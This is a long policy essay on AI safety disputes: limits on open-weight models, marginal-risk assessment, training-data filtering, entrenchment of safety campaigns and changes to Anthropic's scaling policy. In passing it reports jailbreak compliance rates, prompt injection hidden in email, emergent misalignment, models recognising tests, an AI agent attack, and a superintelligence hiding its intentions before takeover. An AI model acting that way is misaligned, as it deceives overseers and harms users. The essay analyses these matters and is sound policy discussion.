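Moving to a foreign model increases the danger only if that model is less safe. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The Manhattan Institute adds that outsiders can hijack Chinese models more easily and that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

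This difference matters more for ordinary companies than for determined criminals, who can strip the safeguards from an American open model too. A business that lets an AI agent read its email needs the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a message, and has no reason to remove that protection. A limit that pushed thousands of such businesses towards models with weaker protection would make it easier to carry out cyberattacks, one of the harms its supporters want to prevent.

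The limit would have little effect on the worst foreign threats. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. He points out that such a government could train a model in secret and never publish it. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals either, since most of them operate outside legitimate American businesses.

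China may also restrict its own open models. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China proposed export controls on advanced AI in October 2026. The draft covers core technologies for models trained on important Chinese data, and models that meet certain thresholds. These include 10^26 calculations in training (the same figure as in SB 1047), two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten best models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry in charge calls the controls limited, and public consultation ran until 15 November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply without doing so now. If China did cut it off, an American limit would be much more effective, because users would have fewer good alternatives.

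### What researchers would lose

Ngo warned that safety advocates might block the research they depend on, and limits on open weights could do this. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say that several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety need the weights. They also note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating an experiment, and that safety filters can make some studies impossible. One team needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including abusive behavior.

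Open and closed models have both contributed to research on "emergent misalignment." Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They found the effect most clearly in GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to train further, and more weakly in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers then used small open models to look for the cause inside the network, which OpenAI's service would not have let them do.

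A limit that applied only to the most capable models would not have affected that research, since the open models involved were far below the frontier. Such a limit would hinder research more if dangerous behaviour appeared only in larger models, because outsiders restricted to older open models could not study it.

American researchers could lose more from a ban on using Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Few safety groups have asked for such a ban, but safety groups could contribute to one by warning about open models in general terms and leaving politicians to decide which to restrict.

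Seger and colleagues would replace some of the lost access with arrangements that let approved researchers study a closed model in depth. This could work well for planned research if someone other than the developer could approve applicants, because a company has little reason to help a critic trying to show that its model is unsafe. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that weights alone are not enough for many studies. To trace the source of a model's biases, for example, researchers need to see the training data, which most developers of open models don't publish.

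In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a closed commercial model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Planned access would not have helped in this case. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can switch off or restrict. It is weaker evidence against all limits, because companies could verify security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions.

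### Power in a few companies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the strongest version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal to license the development of frontier models, but his argument also applies to limits on open weights. A general-purpose model can do almost anything, he wrote, so no one can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a restricted service, while people inside the company that built the model keep full access. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argued, those people will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments, and they can widen it by using the full model to build the next one faster.

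Howard also thought the rules would fail, because weights are only numbers that people can steal, and people can train their own models across many ordinary computers. Hirschman's futility and perversity arguments are usually hard to combine, but Howard could make both because he thought the rules would fail to stop thieves, rich companies and foreign governments but would still restrict everybody else.

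He proposed regulating how people use AI instead. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* explained this view in 2023 with a comparison to hammers. Society lets anyone buy a hammer and benefits from what people build, while punishing those who use one for assault. The comparison works for crimes that hurt a few people at a time and leave a culprit to arrest, but not for an engineered disease, because punishing the person responsible would not stop it from spreading.

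Open weights also distribute power less widely than Howard hoped. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and frontier models cost far more. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not among the few companies that supply advanced chips. Alexander notes that people who download an open model can use it but can't improve it enough to compete with a leading developer, so they depend on Meta or Alibaba to publish the next one.

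Users still gain something from open weights. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition among these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines and decide what the model should refuse. Alexander, though neutral on limits, says people who own their AI are like free farmers, while people who have to rent it are like serfs.

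Critics suspect that some supporters of limits want less competition. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic has never published an open-weight model and would benefit if its competitors couldn't publish them. OpenAI has published one and signed the letter, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* says it is reportedly still lobbying against open weights. Nvidia, on the other side of the debate, sells the chips that people use to run open models. These motives are a reason to check each company's evidence, but they don't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

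Higher prices and fewer competitors are drawbacks for a group that mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't make its position self-defeating. Howard's argument would show that the position is self-defeating if limits on open weights made it much more likely that a company or government would gain permanent control over everyone else. That seems unlikely while several companies compete at the frontier and open models follow within months. It would become more plausible if one company moved far ahead and governments prevented everyone else from catching up.

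### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The main argument for limits is that a developer can publish a model later if it waited too long, but can't take back one it published too early. The developer also can't make people install a safer version, and it can't rely on the model's safeguards because users can remove them. Özcan and colleagues report that thousands of altered versions are already in circulation.

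The case for limiting open-weight models can be strong even when danger is unlikely, but it weakens quickly as the chance rises that someone else will publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose, using invented figures, that holding back a model for six months costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, that publishing it would cause $100 billion of damage if it proved dangerous, and that six months of testing would reveal whether it was. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will publish an equally dangerous model anyway, waiting prevents the damage only one time in ten, so the chance of danger would have to be above 10 per cent.

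Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Howard warned that the effects of regulation might be impossible to undo, and Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium became permanent. NTIA worried that an early ban would prevent researchers from gathering evidence that might show the ban was unnecessary. A limit that ends automatically unless officials renew it would reduce this problem, whereas model weights can't be recalled once they are released.

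Alexander still thinks safety advocates should wait to oppose open weights. The coalition in favour of them is strong, and he expects that fighting it now would use up all the movement's political influence and fail anyway. He also expects warning signs of misuse. If criminals use open models for hacking, the damage will mount until governments act. But a superintelligent AI that planned to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare for that in advance.

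He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, though less confidently. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by private groups killed no one, and he expects AI to make such groups slightly more dangerous before it makes them much more dangerous. A small attack would then frighten governments into acting. He concedes that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to happen before a large one.

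This is good advice about how to use limited influence, but it doesn't address the fact that published models can't be recalled. A government that bans open models after an attack can stop developers from publishing new ones, but the model that helped the attacker remains available to others. Waiting for a warning is therefore safer with hacking than with biology. Defenders can repair the flaws that hackers used, but Amodei notes that defending a population against a new disease takes years even in the best case.

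### Measuring the added risk

Many arguments about open weights go wrong because people judge a model's total danger instead of its marginal risk, meaning the danger its release adds to what already exists. A model that explains how a disease spreads may look alarming, but it adds little if an encyclopaedia contains the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

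1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious that threat is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined left this analysis incomplete. They then applied the steps to two threats. Open models had added little to the danger of criminals finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI as well. But open image models had greatly increased the production of fake sexual images of real people by making them much easier to create. Many of these models could run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so restricting them after release was hardly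 feasible.

The finding about software is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues said it would hold only if the balance between attackers and defenders did not change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026, AI agents could break into a real company on their own. Somebody therefore has to measure the marginal risk again, though attackers do not necessarily have the advantage now, since defenders can use the same abilities. The signatories of the July letter argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

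The result also depends on what people compare the new model with. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by training them to behave maliciously, and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison a moving target, because each release raises the baseline developers use to judge the next.

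Suppose each new open model is 5 per cent more dangerous than the last. Each release adds little, but after ten the danger has risen by 63 per cent. A rule that allowed an increase of at most 25 per cent over a fixed starting point would block the fifth model. But if a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous model, blocking the fifth prevents very little.

A test on the day of release can also miss later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people can train a published model further, and that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It therefore recommends repeating the assessment when circumstances change. Defenders can use the new results to decide what to prepare for, but the published model can't be withdrawn.

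Kapoor and colleagues designed their method to assess deliberate misuse and did not consider whether AI could escape human control. The method also doesn't weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks. A low score therefore offers little reassurance to safety groups whose main fear is loss of control, but those groups still have to make their own case that publishing weights adds to that danger.

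### What a limit in one country could buy

How useful a limit can be depends largely on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks, and Alexander puts it at about six. These are averages, and the gap varies over time. *Beyond the Binary* describes how DeepSeek drew level with OpenAI in early 2025, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released new closed models, and came close again with its next update.

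NTIA calls the lag between closed and open models a "policymaking runway", because officials can see from closed models what open models will soon be able to do. The lag exists because the leading companies already keep their best models closed, so a law requiring them to do so would gain time only if an American company would otherwise have published a model before foreign developers published an equally capable one.

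The table shows how many months an American limit would gain in different circumstances. Both times are measured from when a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of ability. The foreign times come from the UK institute's range, and the American ones are invented.

| When an American company would publish an equally capable model | Foreign open model after 4 months | Foreign open model after 7 months |
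|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4 months gained | 7 months gained |
| After 2 months | 2 months gained | 5 months gained |
| After 6 months | None | 1 month gained |

The last row is closest to the situation in 2026, when Chinese companies published the best open models and American companies mostly followed. A limit on American publication alone would therefore gain very little time. It would gain much more if an American company decided to publish a true frontier model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its strictest tests for that case.

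A joint limit could do more. If China and the United States both held back a dangerous model, and developers elsewhere needed twelve months to match it, the limit would add eight months to the present four. NTIA likewise concluded that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend significantly on agreement with other countries. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they threaten it too.

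Slowing the developers who are catching up might gain more time than forbidding publication. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. He argues that without such distillation, Chinese developers could not stay within a few months of the frontier. His critics answer that distillation is a legitimate technique, and that refusing to sell chips encourages China to make its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

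A lag of a few months between closed and open models helps more against some dangers than others. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can give security teams access first, and they can repair many of the flaws before an open model finds them. Preparing for a new disease would take much longer. If it took two years, the present four-month lag would cover a sixth of that time, and even a twelve-month lag under a joint limit would cover only half.

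### Filtering the training data

Developers can also publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed after much less further training.

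O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering has a serious limit, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it, for example through a search engine. Their models were small by the standards of 2026, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair a flaw usually understands it well enough to exploit one.

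Even so, filtering avoids much of what critics fear from a ban. Businesses would still have a domestic model to download, outside researchers could still examine its weights, and a company that kept an unfiltered version for itself would have an advantage only in a narrow field. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, so the method is practical for a commercial developer. Amodei mentions "modular" training methods, which Anthropic has worked on with the research company AE Studio, as another promising way to make open models safer.

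Foreign developers might not filter their models, and a criminal would choose one that still had the dangerous knowledge. Filtering will therefore protect the public only if most developers near the frontier adopt it. Governments could encourage them to do so. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies an exemption from competition law, so that they can cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule after independent tests. A government could also make filtering a condition of the exemption. Unlike a ban on American releases, this would give companies a reason to offer users a safer alternative to Chinese models.

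## Whether AI safety positions are becoming fixed

The first well-known call for an AI pause dates from March 2023, while anti-nuclear groups have held their position for half a century. But positions can start to become fixed early. By the time economists had measured what replaced closed reactors, anti-nuclear groups already had members, donors and allies who expected them to stay opposed. If AI safety groups are forming similar ties, they may struggle to drop a demand for a pause, or for limits on open weights, even if that demand turns out to make AI more dangerous.

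### Groups built around a demand

PauseAI and Stop AI are named for what they want to happen. If a pause stopped looking like a good idea, they would have to rename themselves or close, whereas the Center for AI Safety could campaign for something else.

PauseAI's American branch also requires members to agree with its proposed solutions, but it welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, Felix De Simone, one of its organisers, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Its members may therefore disagree about the danger and agree only on a pause. New evidence about the danger might not change the group's demand for one, and members who come to doubt the pause have little reason to stay.

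Some campaigners have also made personal sacrifices. Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. Staw's experiment suggests that people find it harder to abandon a cause after making sacrifices for it. Yet at the march Trazzi organised in San Francisco in March 2026, protesters asked only that the heads of AI companies commit to pausing if everyone else does too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. That November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Street campaigners have evidently not settled on a single demand.

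### Donors and political parties

There is less evidence about donors to AI safety groups than Nisbet found about donors to climate groups. Much of the early money for AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, a hostile account, Shultz (2026) points out that the share sale made millionaires or billionaires of many Anthropic employees with ties to the movement. If these employees become the main donors to safety groups, those groups will depend on people whose wealth rises and falls with the value of an AI company.

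That would probably soften demands for a pause, whereas foundation grants may have hardened opposition to reactors. But a delay doesn't always cost shareholders money. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after it said it had postponed training its next model.

Positions on AI safety could also become fixed if each political party came to oppose whatever the other supported. In August 2025 a group of investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who don't. By the following spring it claimed to have raised $140 million. So far the divide has been more between the industry and its critics than between Republicans and Democrats. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Susan Rice, who served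 under three Democratic presidents. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

Politicians risk very little by signing, so their signatures are weak protection against a later split along party lines. De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, says the AI safety movement must avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that overtook climate change.

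### Changes of mind and open quarrels

Several people in the field have publicly changed their minds. Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause but was glad it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he calls that reaction a mistake, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He signed the 2025 Statement. MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades before turning to it, and its president, Nate Soares, spoke at the March protest.

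The change on open weights has been quieter. Holly Elmore, who led the 2023 protest at Meta, runs PauseAI's American branch, but Alexander says most safety organisations are now neutral on the issue. A group that lets a demand lapse avoids embarrassment, but outsiders can't tell whether it has changed its mind or is waiting for a better moment.

Safety advocates also criticise each other openly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped create it. Days before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe lab. In December Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than federal AI law, but called the standards Anthropic is trying to spread "woefully inadequate".

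These quarrels are a healthy sign, but if they end in a split, each side can become more uniform. When Brower left the Sierra Club, he founded an organisation where few people would have defended a reactor. For now, the AI safety movement as a whole shows few signs that its positions are becoming fixed, though the groups named after a pause are at greater risk of this.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

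Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argued that a popular campaign would make this problem much worse. He wrote that people commit to a vague idea and a specific demand, then judge their movement by whether it wins that demand. Changing the demand feels like betrayal and often splits the movement. That is manageable when the goal stays the same, as it did for campaigners who wanted Britain to leave the European Union. But useful AI policy depends on things that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and which stage of training adds the most ability. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level, or around limiting training to 10^25 calculations, would by now be demanding something unworkable.

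Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. A fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe is invisible, so leaders have no agreed number to cite when justifying a new demand to their members. He expects people with broader grievances against technology companies to take over.

Leicht also thinks a manufactured movement would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine, and that evidence that safety donors had organised it would have weakened its effect. He fears that protesters' worst behaviour would harm experts' reputations too. That fear looked more reasonable after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. The man police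 arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Leicht would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Supporters of a movement reply that politics will happen with or without them. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI somehow and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, wants to recruit people worried about their children or a nearby data centre, concerns he regards as "side roads" to the main one. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so a campaign about extinction alone would stay small. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab,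 which studies protest movements, told Transformer that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She also said that a radical group can help more moderate groups. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her organisation credits them with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping moderate groups win policy changes.

The Sierra Club's history only partly supports Leicht, because a large membership can restrain leaders as well as lock them into a position. In the 1960s, ordinary members twice voted to keep the agreement on Diablo Canyon, while a faction of the leadership wanted to break it. In 2023, the pressure to harden the policy came from local activists.

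Leicht's point about the missing number is stronger, but small expert groups can't measure the risk of catastrophe either. Sherman's coalition would have a separate weakness. Someone who opposes a data centre over its water use has no reason to ask whether the company will train the same model elsewhere, just as Martin Litton had no reason to ask what would replace a reactor.

### Conditions without a test

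A group can keep its position from becoming fixed by saying in advance what would end its opposition. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, seems to do this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The table compares those terms with the Sierra Club's "pending" clause, the 2023 letter and an invented alternative.

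| Demand | What would end it | Who decides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club, 1974 | Solving the problems of safety, waste and weapons, among other conditions | Nobody named | None |
| Open letter, 2023 | The end of the pause period | No judge needed | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | None |
| Invented alternative | 80 per cent of a panel of 50 researchers accept the safety case for a particular system, and 60 per cent of voters approve | The panel and a referendum | First decision after two years, then every two years |

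A ban with an undefined end condition can become permanent because nobody ever has to declare the condition met. If 70 per cent of researchers considered a system safe, opponents of the ban could call that a consensus and supporters could call it a serious split, and the Statement's wording would allow either reading. The Statement sets no date for settling the question, so nobody has to discuss it, and the ban stays in place. The phrase "not lifted before" also makes consensus and public support necessary for ending the ban but not necessarily sufficient, so a signatory could accept that both exist and still oppose lifting it. The organisers can't easily tighten the wording, because they would need to ask more than 70,000 people to sign again.

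Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to this part of the Statement. He said he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised because he had assumed the organisers added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

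Defenders answer that a public statement doesn't need the detail of a draft law. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement lets people find out how many others share their concern, and that they can then work out a plan.

This is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators eventually had to set a minimum working age, and a ban on superintelligence would need similar decisions. The Statement is barely a year old, and no one has yet presented a system that might meet its conditions. Whether positions have become fixed will be clearer when a legislature drafts a ban, because groups that then refuse to name a test or a judge will be repeating the Sierra Club's mistake.

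### The value of a firm position

Flexibility also has risks. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller could get only $16,000 from anyone else. They might settle on any price in between. But if the buyer first makes a binding bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total. The seller can see that the buyer won't agree to that and has to take $16,000.

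Similarly, legislators who know that a safety group will settle for a transparency rule have little reason to offer it an enforceable limit on training. But a commitment works only if the other side knows what would satisfy it. A company can't tell how to bring about a "broad scientific consensus", so it gains nothing by trying. A precise condition is therefore easier to bargain with, as well as easier to revise.

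AI safety commitments can weaken, as Anthropic's pledge to pause training did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge.

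Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead.

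Anthropic knew about competitive pressure from the start. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version already let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and the second extended this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic learned from experience that thresholds are hard to measure. The change therefore looks like a mixture of learning and giving way to competition.

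Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later preferred the rewrite to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

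In Schelling's terms, the pledge was weak from the beginning because Anthropic could release itself from it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. An April 2026 update clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). It did so in November, when it postponed training and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, halted the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic still paused without the pledge, but the length of any pause depends on its own judgement.

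### Ways to keep a position open to revision

**Sunset clauses** end a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The United States has used one for nuclear power since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. Congress meant the limit to last ten years, until private insurers had more experience. It has renewed the limit every time, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 2065. The deadlines forced Congress to reconsider the terms, and in 1975 it made reactor owners share more of the cost of an accident. But they did not end the limit, which the nuclear industry wanted to keep.

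A ban on AI development would face the opposite pressure, because the companies affected would want it to expire. If a one-year ban needed annual renewal and each vote had an 80 per cent chance of passing, the ban would have about a one in three chance of lasting six years. Campaigners who fear a permanent danger have good reason to dislike those odds, and could ask for longer terms or for a rule that officials must publish a review before each vote.

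**Published triggers** commit a developer or government to act when a measurement reaches a set level. Anthropic's triggers worked fairly well at first. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Other companies adopted similar policies. The trigger for automated AI research performed much worse. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said its latest model had not reached that point, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the trigger with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at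 the 2018–24 pace into one. The company also started publishing regular reports on the risks of all its models, which partly makes up for this.

Even with the new trigger, people could easily disagree about whether it has been met. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That sounds close to the threshold, but METR's comparison starts from a different period than the trigger's and may measure a different kind of progress. An outside judge would make the trigger much more useful.

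**Recorded forecasts** let people check later whether the beliefs behind a position were right. In the best-known case, the biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon in 1980 that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, as a growing population used up resources. All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07 in 1990. He did not give up his views on population, and neither man had promised to change his position if he lost.

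Anthropic now records forecasts about its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) tracks a goal set in February 2026 to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" that it would meet it, and declared success on 6 October 2026. Such records make it harder to rewrite a goal after missing it, though Anthropic chose this goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

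A group that wants an American pause could test its policy directly with a forecast. It could record how much of the roughly seven-month American lead it expects China to close in the first six months of the pause, name an outside organisation to measure the loss, and promise to withdraw its support if the loss exceeded, say, four months.
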